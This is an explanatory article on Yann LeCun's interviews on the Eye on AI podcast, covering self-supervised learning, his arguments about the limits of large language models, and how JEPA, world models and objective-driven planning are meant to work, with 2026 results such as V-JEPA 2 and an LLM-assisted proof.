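# Yann LeCun's interviews on the Eye on AI podcast

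## What are the Eye on AI interviews, and what idea do they start from?

Eye on AI is a podcast about artificial intelligence research, hosted by the journalist Craig S. Smith. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped make deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) work, has given it at least three full interviews, in June 2019, February 2023 and November 2023. In the first, he discussed a way of training machines that he expected to lead to human-level intelligence. By the second, large language models (LLMs), which use a version of that method to learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, had become famous, and LeCun came on to explain what he thought they lacked. In the third, he also discussed whether AI threatens society.

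LeCun studied engineering at ESIEE in Paris and earned a doctorate at Sorbonne Université. He then did postdoctoral research in Toronto, joined Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, in 1988, and became a professor at New York University in 2003, according to the biography in NYU's *JEPA, World Models, Planning, and the Future of AI* (2025). He is known largely for his work on convolutional neural networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks, according to the citation reproduced by Penn Engineering. Facebook, now Meta, hired him in 2013 as founding director of its AI research laboratory, and he was its chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to Brown University's *Lemley Family Leadership Lecture*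 (2026). He held that post during all three interviews. He has since left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs.

Smith is a former New York Times correspondent. According to Eye on A.I. (2026), his aim for the podcast is to put incremental advances into a broader context. The early guests were varied. Two weeks before LeCun, Smith interviewed Trae Stephens and Brian Schimpf of the defence contractor Anduril.

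The dates and subjects of the interviews appear in three sets of show notes: Eye on A.I. (2019), Eye on A.I. (2023) and Eye on A.I.'s *Yann LeCun on World Models, AI Threats and Open-Sourcing* (2023).

| Date | Episode | Length | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2019 | Episode 17 | about 57 minutes | LeCun's first computer; how music led him to computer science; self-supervised learning |
| 16 February 2023 | "Filling the Gap in Large Language Models" | about 55 minutes | Limits of LLMs; the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), LeCun's proposed remedy |
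| 2 November 2023 | Episode 150, "Yann LeCun on World Models, AI Threats and Open-Sourcing" | about 55 minutes | World models; learning from video and from text; AI as a threat; open-source AI |

Smith also opened 2020 with a compilation, episode 30, which replays highlights from the previous year's guests, including LeCun. The podcast's site, Eye on A.I., has downloadable transcripts of episodes 17 and 30. According to the timed chapter list for episode 150, the discussion of whether AI is a threat to society lasts more than nine minutes and the one on open source nearly eleven, while the chapter on JEPA and the challenges of learning lasts five and a half.

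The table lists the known full interviews, but there may be others. LeCun is not among the guests listed for May to July 2024, the winter of 2025–26 or the early summer of 2026, but My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Eye On A.I* (2025) catalogues 358 episodes.

### Three ways to train a machine

The 2019 episode centres on self-supervised learning, which is easiest to understand by comparison with the two methods LeCun hoped it would largely replace.

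In supervised learning, a network learns from examples that people have labelled. Someone marks thousands of photographs "cow" or "not cow", the network predicts the label of each, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its next prediction is a little closer. This works very well for narrow tasks, but it depends on people to label the data, and the result can be brittle. A network trained only on pictures of cows in fields may fail on a cow lying on a beach. The beach example comes from Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), an essay by LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra that is the fullest statement of the idea from the years just after the interview.

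Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with a reward. The system acts, observes the result, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that preceded a good one. In a game such as chess or Go, the result comes only at the end, so a whole game provides very little information, and most of the work is determining which of the many moves led to the win or loss.

Self-supervised learning needs neither labels nor rewards. The training procedure hides part of the data and has the network predict it from the rest. The hidden part is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data.

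LeCun and Misra's example with words is the sentence "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna". To fill the first gap, the network computes a score *s* for every word in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

*p*(word *i*) = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

The probabilities add up to 1. Suppose "lion" gets 0.4, "cheetah" 0.3, and everything else shares the remaining 0.3. If the hidden word was "lion", a standard penalty is −ln 0.4, about 0.92, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty would be about 0.1. The network doesn't have to be certain, but it does have to rate lions and cheetahs as plausible here and house cats as implausible. Meta AI argues that, over enough text, this training forces a network to encode what words mean, their grammatical roles and, eventually, what whole passages are about.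 An LLM does the same thing, except that the gap is always at the end, so it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

In video, the hidden part can be what happens next. For example, the network receives a second of film in which a ball rolls towards the edge of a table, and has to predict the frames of the following second. A network that did this reliably across all sorts of clips would need to have learned something about gravity and solid objects, even though nobody had labelled a frame "falling".

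Hiding parts of the data and training the network to fill them in also provides more corrections than labelling does. The network gets one correction from a labelled photograph, but 150 from a thousand-word passage with 150 words hidden. The supply of unlabelled text and video is also enormous.

### The 2019 interview

In episode 17 of Eye on A.I., according to Smith's notes, he and LeCun talked about LeCun's first computer, how music drew LeCun into computer science, and self-supervised learning. Smith wrote that LeCun believed this work would lead to machines with human-level intelligence.

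This view was contested in 2019. Six episodes earlier, Smith had interviewed Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and had introduced reinforcement learning as the branch of AI most likely to reach human-level general intelligence. LeCun, by contrast, said at a 2020 conference that humans and animals learn most of what they learn in a self-supervised way, by observing, rather than by reinforcement, VentureBeat reported.

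LeCun sets out his reasons most compactly in *Learning From Observation*, a short essay looking ahead to 2020, published a few months after the interview. The essay starts by comparing how people and machines learn to drive. Many people learn to drive fairly safely in about 20 hours of practice. Programs that learn by imitating human drivers need hundreds of thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning needs millions, so the machines must be missing something large.

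LeCun argues that machines lack a model of the world. A learner driver already knows that cars do not pass through walls, and only needs to learn the pedals and the rules. Babies can hardly act on anything in their first months, so they cannot gain this kind of knowledge mainly by trial and error, and nobody labels what they see. They learn it by watching. LeCun concluded that machines should learn the same way, by predicting parts of the world that are hidden or have not happened yet.

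LeCun extended this idea in the abstract of *Could Machines Learn Like Humans?*, a Simons Foundation lecture from his Facebook years. He wrote that a system that can predict outcomes can also compare courses of action before trying them, and that good predictive models may underlie intuition, reasoning and common sense. A training method based on prediction could therefore come to look like a route to human-level intelligence, because it produces a model of the world that makes planning possible.

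The first half of this argument seems strong. The gap in driving practice is real and very large, and prior knowledge is the obvious explanation. The second half is less convincing, because a newborn's brain is also the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and we can't tell from the 20-hour figure what a person learned by watching and what they were born ready to learn. Even if babies learn mostly by observation, it doesn't follow that they do it by hiding frames and predicting them, or that this procedure would give a machine the same knowledge. LeCun and Misra were fairly careful about this in 2021. They called it "a working hypothesis" that common sense makes up the bulk of intelligence, and described self-supervision as one step towards human-level intelligence, with many more surely to come. That is a much weaker claim than Smith's one-line summary of 2019, in which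 the method itself would take us to human-level intelligence.

### What happened to the expectation

In his essay, LeCun expected self-supervised learning to succeed with images and video in 2020, as it already had with language. BERT, a network that Google trained to fill in masked words, and several successors held the records on all the major language benchmarks. LeCun said the main obstacle was that nobody had a good way to represent uncertainty about a picture, but he thought researchers were so close that they would probably find one soon.

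Self-supervised learning did then work for images, up to a point. In 2021 Meta AI reported on SEER, a network trained on a billion unlabelled public Instagram pictures. After further training on labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, SEER's first choice of label was right 84.2% of the time, ahead of the best earlier self-supervised systems. But SEER learned by matching altered versions of the same picture, which avoids the prediction problem, rather than by filling in missing pixels.

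That problem is the number of possibilities. A vocabulary has perhaps tens of thousands of words, and a computer can give each of them a probability. But even a tiny greyscale video frame, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 possible shades for each pixel, could be any of 256 to the power 10,000 different images, a number with about 24,000 digits. No network can score them all, and almost all of them are meaningless static. In 2021, barely a year after the year in which LeCun had expected the breakthrough, he and Misra wrote that there might never be a suitable way to represent probabilities over all possible video frames.

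One of LeCun's slides from January 2024 reads "Self-Supervised Learning has taken over the world", and lists text, images, video, 3D models, speech and proteins as examples (LeCun, 2024). Two years later, in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika for the journal *Daedalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that he had advocated self-supervised learning for many years without expecting it to succeed primarily in language, which had not particularly interested him. He had spent at least ten years working on video prediction. His theory was that a system able to predict video would have learned that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently, and that "if we can do video, we can do everything". He was surprised by how well a simple form of prediction worked for text, but video turned out to be much harder.

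The surprise itself predates the first Eye on AI interview, at least in part, since BERT came out in 2018 and LeCun's essay already treats the success in language as settled. What he got wrong at the time of the interview was the sequel. He took text for the first of several domains to fall in quick succession, with video close behind, and he was off by years. (He was more patient elsewhere. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal (2020) he gave a machine that learns how the world works from video, audio and text "the next decade or two", a window that is still open.)

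LeCun was largely right about the method, and earlier than most. Self-supervised prediction became the foundation of the most capable AI systems of the following years. Those systems were trained on text, the kind of data that had interested him least, and by February 2023, when he returned to Smith's podcast, he was arguing that text would not be enough.

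## Why did LeCun say language models would not reach human-level intelligence?

LeCun returned to Smith's podcast in February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release. According to the Eye on A.I. show notes, he said that LLMs often miss the nuances of language and so make errors, and he proposed JEPA as a remedy. This is a mild version of his case and a slightly odd one, because he usually complains that LLMs are so fluent that people overlook how little else they can do.

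Smith returned to the subject a month later in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. His article, *Hallucinations could blunt ChatGPT's success* (2023), is about hallucinations, generated text that reads well but is false or makes no sense. Smith contrasted LeCun's view with that of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of ChatGPT's creators, who was confident that the problem would disappear with time. According to a summary by the newsletter Turing Post, LeCun thought that human feedback would not be enough and that the underlying architecture had to change.

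The show notes do not mention the article, so it is unclear whether Smith took its LeCun quotations from the podcast or from a separate conversation. In a post that March, LeCun (2023) called it a "very nice article" and answered its main question by saying that AI systems ultimately need to be grounded in reality and that learning from language alone is not enough.

He gave his reasons at more length a year later in the slides of a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), and in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

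### What text leaves out

LeCun told Fridman that intelligent behaviour requires an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He said LLMs had none of these, or had them only in a very primitive form.

LeCun spent the most time on the physical world. People write for readers who share their experience, so they leave out what everybody knows. Hardly anyone writes down that a cup pushed off a table goes down and not sideways, which babies learn long before they can read. Fridman objected that text might still contain this knowledge in scattered form. If he knocked his cup over, he said, LeCun would make fun of him, and a network could work out from a trillion such jokes that cups fall and sometimes break. LeCun replied that most of what people learn as babies is not described in text at all.

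Sutskever took the opposite view in a talk in March 2023, the month of the Spectrum article. He argued that text reflects the world that produced it, so a network trained to predict text learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of that world (quoted in Miessler, *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*). This is plausible, because a network needs some internal stand-in for gravity to predict the next word after "she let go of the cup and it", even if nobody has explained gravity to it.

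Neither argument shows how much a network can learn about the physical world this way. It can probably learn much of what people easily put into words, but much less about things like how hard to grip a wet glass. LLM developers have also added images to the training data. LeCun dismissed the image-reading LLMs of early 2024 as "hacks", saying that their developers had not trained them on video and that they still had no real grasp of intuitive physics.

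### What training rewards

A second argument is that training rewards an LLM for predicting the token the writer used, whether or not the sentence was true. If thousands of web pages attribute the same invented remark to Einstein, training pushes the network towards repeating the attribution. When the training text contains little useful information on a question, the most probable continuation may still be a confident answer, because people mostly publish confident answers.

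Sutskever's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network is trained to predict which one they will prefer, and further training pushes the LLM towards answers that the second network scores highly. This gives the LLM a crude objective other than imitation. The Decoder, a technology news site, explained that OpenAI's ranking method showed which of two answers was better but not by how much, and that the raters often lacked the information to judge.

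LeCun's own objection was that the prompts used in training are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. He told Fridman that people tend to ask similar questions, so feedback might fix the answers to 80% of what they ask, but the remaining questions are endlessly varied. He said a system could easily go wrong outside that fraction, for example if someone added an essentially random string of characters to the prompt or swapped a few words of an English question for the same words in another language.

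This objection depends on the assumption that good behaviour doesn't carry over from the questions covered in training to other questions. Some of it clearly does, or ChatGPT would have been useless for unusual questions. But Sutskever later became less confident about this. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains, and can keep alternating between them. He speculated that reinforcement learning might be making models too narrowly focused. According to a summary of the interview, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he called LLMs' ability to generalise "inadequate", which is much closer to LeCun's worry than to his own 2023 forecast.

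### Planning and memory

LLMs are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. LeCun contrasted this with how people talk. He speaks French and English, and when he explains a mathematical idea, he works out what he wants to say before it matters which language he will use. He compared an LLM to someone who answers a question automatically while busy with something else.

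He supported this by arguing that an LLM spends the same amount of computation on every token, because it runs its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each one. It therefore uses the same computation on an easy question as on an impossible one if the answers are equally long, whereas a person would spend longer on the harder question.

Language models' memory is similarly limited. After training, the network's internal numbers stop changing, and nothing from one conversation carries over to the next unless other software stores it and feeds it back in.

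The computation argument overlooks that a model can do more computation by writing more tokens. LeCun came close to pointing this out himself when he told Fridman that the total effort is proportional to the number of tokens. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 10-token answer does about a thousand times as much computation as one that answers straight away. Later "reasoning" models do this, after reinforcement learning that rewards correct results. LeCun had considered a related method, in which an LLM generates many answers and selects the best, and called it "horribly inefficient". It may be, but an inefficient method can still work with enough computing power. He also expected dialogue systems that plan their answers to arrive within a few years, though he thought their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs.

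### Do errors compound?

The most mathematical of LeCun's arguments is in the Harvard slides. Suppose that every token carries a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability of getting through one token safely is 1 − *e*, and the probability of getting through *n* of them is

*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is entirely right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 500 tokens about 0.7% of the time. A more accurate model has the same problem with longer answers. With *e* = 0.001, a 500-token answer is right 61% of the time, but a 5,000-token answer is right less than 1% of the time. LeCun concludes on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)."

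The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions are questionable. The first is that errors are independent, so the risk is the same at every token, whatever came before. LeCun told Fridman that this was "a very strong assumption", and it greatly affects the result. A model could still get 1% of its tokens wrong overall but make all its mistakes on the tenth of questions it knows little about, where 10% of its tokens would be wrong. Nine in ten of its answers would then be entirely correct, however long they were.

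The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. Suppose instead that a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back on track at each later token. With *e* still at 0.01, the chance that the answer is on track levels off at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, as the answer gets longer, instead of falling towards zero.

LeCun could reply that an answer the model can still correct never left the set of correct answers. If a model writes "17 × 24 = 398, no, 408", the final result is right, so the 398 shouldn't count as an error. But then *e* covers only the mistakes from which no good answer can follow. That rate must be far lower than the rate of ordinary slips, and LeCun offered no measurement of it. His formula applies only if *e* excludes the slips a model can correct, but *e* is large only if it includes them. He needs both a large *e* and a formula that applies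 to show that long answers are hopeless. His argument is still a good explanation of why early chatbots, which seldom went back over their own work, tended to drift in long answers.

### The four-year-old and the internet

LeCun also tried to estimate how much information text leaves out by comparing an LLM's training data with what a small child sees. He has used at least two versions of the calculation. The earlier one is in the Harvard slides, and the later one comes from an interview clip described in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

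| | LeCun's Harvard slides | Clip described by IT之家 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 20–30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Data from the eyes | 20 million bytes a second | 2 million bytes a second |
| Total seen by the child | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
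| Child compared with LLM | 50 times as much | about the same |

The child's total is 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, multiplied by 2 million bytes a second, which gives 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The tenfold cut in the eyes' data rate was a sensible correction. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a post checking LeCun's claims, had found an estimate of about 2 million bytes a second for both eyes together, and suggested that the real information content was probably orders of magnitude lower still.

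The correction weakens the argument more than LeCun has acknowledged. When the child was thought to have taken in 50 times as much data as a language model, he could say that text didn't contain enough data. He now treats the totals as equal but draws much the same conclusion. In July 2026 he told the RAISE conference that "a four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. The comparison still shows how quickly a child takes in data, since a person would need about 400,000 years to read that much text, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. But equal totals can't show that only one kind of data is sufficient for intelligence.

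Raw bytes are a poor measure of usable information. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing, because each moment is nearly identical to the last. Fridman pointed out that language is already very compressed, since people have picked out what was worth saying. Some of the redundancy in vision is useful, because a network can only learn to predict what is partly predictable. Blindness is a stronger objection to the argument, since people born blind receive none of these bytes and grow up as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun told Fridman that touch has a bandwidth similar to that of vision, which may be part of an answer, and blind children do have years of contact with the physical world. But the argument would then depend on that contact rather than on the 10¹⁴ bytes from the eyes.

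### What the models did in 2026

In his Harvard slides, LeCun listed "reasoning, planning, math" and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators among the things autoregressive LLMs were not good for.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's LLM. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

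As a test of the compounding-error formula, this is about as severe as one could ask for. Allow the proof only one token per line, which is far too few, and suppose that Claude made just one fatal error per million tokens. The formula then puts the chance of a correct proof at about 1 in 24 million. The proof exists because errors in Lean are not fatal. The checker rejects a bad step, and the model can try again. (It did not have to be elegant. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages and is nearly unreadable.)

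The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic of LLMs, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that AI could not have done it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months. That guidance affects how much of the planning to credit to Claude, but it matters less to whether LLMs can do mathematics at all, because other results involved much less guidance. In October OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them the next day over an error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...". Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reported in "New Math from OpenAI" that the model had received about 4,000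 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

The evidence is more mixed for tasks in the physical world, which are central to LeCun's argument. In "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had LLMs control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That should surprise anyone who took LeCun to mean that an LLM could never turn its knowledge into bodily movement. But the robot was simulated, and the model failed in the other 39 episodes.

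LeCun appears not to have commented publicly on either result by early December 2026, but his statements from earlier in the year suggest what he might say. In April he told an audience at Brown that "AI sucks" because current systems manipulate language convincingly but have no real understanding of physical reality or causality, according to French Tech Journal's *Brown University 2026 Lemley Lecture featuring AI pioneer Yann LeCun*. In Seoul on 12 October, five weeks before the Riemann proof, he said that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information in the real world is much harder to predict, according to IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which draws on The Korea Herald.

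So LeCun had already dropped mathematics from the list of things LLMs can't do. His explanation for their success is hard to accept, though, because nobody could have predicted the steps of a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. But in both mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result, which gives reinforcement learning a reliable reward and lets the model find its own mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, drew this lesson from the proof and expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Clearing a dinner table is also easy to test, at least in a simulator, so the limit of what LLMs can do may not be where LeCun puts it.

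### Are these still the systems LeCun criticised?

Some of what LeCun said about LLMs was wrong however it is interpreted. LLMs can do advanced mathematics and use tools. Although they do a fixed amount of computation per token, they can solve hard problems by using more tokens. Errors also don't ruin every long answer.

LeCun's broader claim, that autoregressive LLMs "cannot approach human-level intelligence", is harder to judge because the systems have changed since he made it. He could say that he was criticising networks trained to imitate text, and that the successes came from adding reinforcement learning to supply a goal other than imitation, proof checkers to catch errors, and outside software to store notes. His statement on the Big Technology Podcast that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI allows for such additions. If they amount to the "major redesign" that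 his slide called for, the 2026 results are compatible with what he said and even support it slightly.

But LeCun had a different redesign in mind. He told Fridman that future systems would work out an answer in an abstract space of representations, adjusting it until it scored well, and only then turn it into words. The reasoning models still write one token after another and do much of their reasoning in those tokens. The companies he was criticising also made the additions themselves, building them onto the kind of model he had called "doomed". If an LLM with reinforcement learning and a proof checker no longer counts as an LLM, his prediction becomes very hard to refute, since any LLM that succeeds will have had something added to it.

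His claims about the physical world don't depend on this question of definition. His earlier essay used the example of a learner driver, and he has since added a ten-year-old who can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go, which he said no robot could do. In Seoul he returned to driving, pointing out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, in all conditions. A language model that completes six in ten simulated tasks is not yet enough to refute these claims.

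## How are JEPA and world models meant to work?

LeCun's alternative to the LLM is a system that learns how the world behaves mostly by watching it, then uses its predictions to decide what to do. JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture, is his method for learning to predict. It is meant to produce a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. A planner then searches for actions with good predicted results. LeCun described parts of this design in both of the 2023 Eye on AI episodes. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper he posted online in June 2022, contains the technical detail.

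LeCun wrote that other people had already formulated almost all of the ideas in the paper, and that he was proposing a way to fit them together. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on related neural networks in the early 1990s, thinks LeCun still claimed too much. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, an interview with LeCun about the paper, Schmidhuber replied that his own papers contained most of what LeCun had listed as his main contributions.

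### Why not predict the picture?

LeCun's usual example is a self-driving car. It needs to predict where the other cars are going, and whether a child will run after a ball. Nobody can predict in detail how the leaves on roadside trees will move in the wind or how a pond behind them will ripple, and the car doesn't need to.

A network trained to predict every pixel can't skip unpredictable details. Suppose leaves and water fill 30% of the frame and a child fills 1%. If every pixel counts equally, the leaves and water carry thirty times as much weight in training as the child, although much of their motion can't be predicted. When many futures are possible, the network may also do best by averaging them, which produces a blur.

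LeCun told ZDNET that he gave up on this kind of prediction around 2020, because attempts to train networks on images the way BERT had learned from text had been "a complete failure". He blamed the number of possible video frames, the obstacle he and Misra had described in 2021.

LeCun thinks science offers a solution. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he gave the example of the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position or speed of any single molecule. The law works because it ignores almost everything about the gas. JEPA is an attempt to make a network find descriptions like this by itself.

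### JEPA step by step

Let *x* be a short video of a car approaching a fork in the road, and *y* the video of what happens next.

1. An encoder network turns *x* into a representation, *s*(*x*), which is a list of numbers.
2. An encoder, which may be a different network, turns *y* into *s*(*y*).
3. A predictor network takes *s*(*x*) and produces a guess at *s*(*y*).
4. The training procedure measures the distance between the guess and *s*(*y*), and adjusts the networks to make it smaller.

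In symbols, the error is

*E*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *D*(*s*(*y*), Pred(*s*(*x*), *z*))

where *D* is a measure of distance. If the representation consisted only of the car's position, lane and speed, the guess might be (12, 1, 9) and the encoding of the real video (11, 1, 10). Adding up the differences gives an error of 2. (In a real JEPA nobody chooses what the numbers stand for, and there are far more of them.)

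The extra input *z* represents what *x* doesn't determine. In this example, *z* could be 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right. The predictor makes one prediction for each value, and only the smaller error counts. Without *z*, the predictor might do best by predicting a path between the two roads.

The model doesn't need a switch like this for leaves, because two videos that differ only in how the leaves moved can have the same representation. In that case, the model has nothing to predict about the leaves.

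### Representation collapse

With this procedure, the network can reach zero error without learning anything. If both encoders output zeros for every video, the predictor only has to output zeros too. Researchers call this representation collapse. An ordinary network that predicts pixels can't fail in this way, because its targets are fixed.

LeCun's answer is that training should reduce the error while also making *s*(*x*) and *s*(*y*) as informative as possible about the two videos and keeping the information in *z* to a minimum. The limit on *z* matters because a large enough *z* could contain *s*(*y*), and the predictor could then copy it without using the first video.

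VICReg, one method in his paper, adds two penalties computed over a batch of examples. The first applies when any number in the representation varies too little from one example to the next, so the model is penalized for always producing zeros. The second applies when two numbers rise and fall together, since a number that is always double another adds no information.

Meta's best-known JEPA, the video model V-JEPA 2, uses a different method. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, made the encoder for *y* a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the encoder for *x*, and stopped the training error from adjusting the *y* encoder directly. This works in practice, but the error itself doesn't penalise collapse. Some newer systems have gone back to an explicit penalty. *MA-JEPA* (2026) uses SIGReg, a penalty introduced by Randall Balestriero and LeCun in 2025,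 which pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped spread that is the same in every direction.

Avoiding collapse doesn't ensure that the network keeps the right details. JEPA favours predictable details, and the leaves in LeCun's example happen to be both unpredictable and unimportant. But a child deciding whether to run into the road is hard to predict and extremely important to a driver, while the brickwork on a nearby house is easy to predict and useless. LeCun acknowledges in his paper that the design of the networks implicitly determines which details they keep. He suggests also training the system to predict quantities that people already know matter for the task. That seems sensible, but it brings back some of the human guidance that self-supervised learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

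The show notes for the February 2023 episode describe JEPA as embedding text and images jointly. The paper allows this, because *x* and *y* can be different kinds of data, and it mentions video and audio as a possible pair. But its main examples are earlier and later parts of the same scene, and mixing text with images isn't the purpose of the design. JEPA also isn't an obvious cure for errors in language. Litman (2026) points out in *The Annotated JEPA* that LeCun designed it for data in which predicting every detail wastes capacity, and text doesn't have this problem in the same way.

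### From prediction to planning

A world model predicts the next state of the world, *s′*, from the present state *s* and a proposed action *a*:

*s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*)

A JEPA becomes a world model if *x* is the present, *y* is the next moment, and the predictor also receives the action. Other researchers use "world model" more loosely. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, applies it to models that learn how light falls on a surface or how a garden looks from a new angle (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). LeCun wants a world model to let a system "predict the consequences of its own actions".

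With such a model, a machine can try out actions before taking them. It feeds the first predicted state back into *f* with a second action, then a third, and gives each imagined future a cost. In slides from July 2023, LeCun (2023) called systems of this kind objective-driven AI. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total:

total cost = task cost + guardrail cost

The task cost measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and the guardrail cost penalises unsafe states whatever the task is.

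For example, a robot arm has to move a mug of hot coffee to a spot 30 cm to the right, and somebody's hand is resting on the table 20 cm along the way. The arm moves 10 cm at a time and plans three moves ahead. The task cost is the mug's predicted distance from the spot after the third move, in centimetres, and the guardrail cost is 100 if the mug passes over the hand.

| Plan | Predicted result | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
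|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, right, right | Reaches the spot, passing over the hand | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B: forward, right, right | Ends 10 cm short and 10 cm to one side | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| C: stay still | Ends 30 cm away | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The arm chooses plan B but makes only the first move, then looks again and repeats the search from its new position. It goes round the hand and reaches the spot in five moves. If the guardrail cost had been 10 instead of 100, the arm would have chosen plan A, with a total cost of 10, so its behaviour depends on how the designers weight the costs as well as on the predictions.

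Engineers have used this kind of planning, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. They traditionally wrote the equations for *f* by hand, but LeCun wants the machine to learn them. In his 2022 design, part of the cost function is also learned, and it predicts trouble after the last planned move. The rest is hard-wired so that training can't change it.

Longer tasks are harder to plan because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of moves. LeCun therefore proposes stacking JEPAs, so that an upper one makes rough predictions over long periods and sets subgoals, and a lower one finds the actions that achieve them. People plan a commute in a similar way, with subgoals such as getting to the station rather than a list of muscle movements. He admitted that hierarchical planning was "a difficult topic with few solutions".

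### GAIA-1 and the case for generating video

LeCun and Smith spent about five minutes of episode 150 on world models and GAIA-1, according to Eye on A.I.'s chapter list. GAIA-1, a model from the British self-driving company Wayve, takes driving video, text and the car's actions, and generates video of what might happen next. It converts frames into tokens, predicts the next tokens much as an LLM does, and uses another network to turn the predicted tokens back into pictures.

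GAIA-1 fits the formula *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*), since it can show what happens if the car turns left. It doesn't predict raw pixels directly either, but unlike JEPA, it needs tokens detailed enough to redraw the scene, including the leaves. LeCun has little faith in this approach, and told Manyika that many people had tried to "tokenize the world" in recent years and that it "doesn't work that well".

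Generated video does have the advantage that people can watch it. If GAIA-1 makes a cyclist vanish, an engineer can see the mistake, whereas an error in a JEPA's prediction is a difference between two long lists of numbers. But a planner may need to compare thousands of possible futures before each move, and it doesn't need a detailed video of each one.

### V-JEPA 2

Assran and colleagues tested much of this with V-JEPA 2, which they trained on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict the representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and used labels to train a small classifier on its output, to find out what the representations contained.

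The best version of V-JEPA 2 identified the action 77.3% of the time on Something-Something v2, a collection of clips in which the motion matters more than the objects, but it received longer clips and sharper images than the other models. In the same set-up as the others, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%, against 69.7% for InternVideo2, another video model, and 50.7% for DINOv2, which learned from still images. V-JEPA 2 was slightly behind some rivals at recognising objects in photographs. The models had different training data, so V-JEPA 2's lead on these clips can't be attributed to its method alone. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, had reached 56.1% on the same clips in a similar test, which is far behind V-JEPA 2 but not a "complete failure".

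The team also tested prediction on Epic-Kitchens-100, a set of cooking videos. Given a clip that ended one second before an action began, the model had to predict the action from more than 3,500 possibilities. It scored 39.7 recall-at-5, meaning the right answer was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the actions. The previous best was 27.6. Accuracy fell when the model had to predict further ahead.

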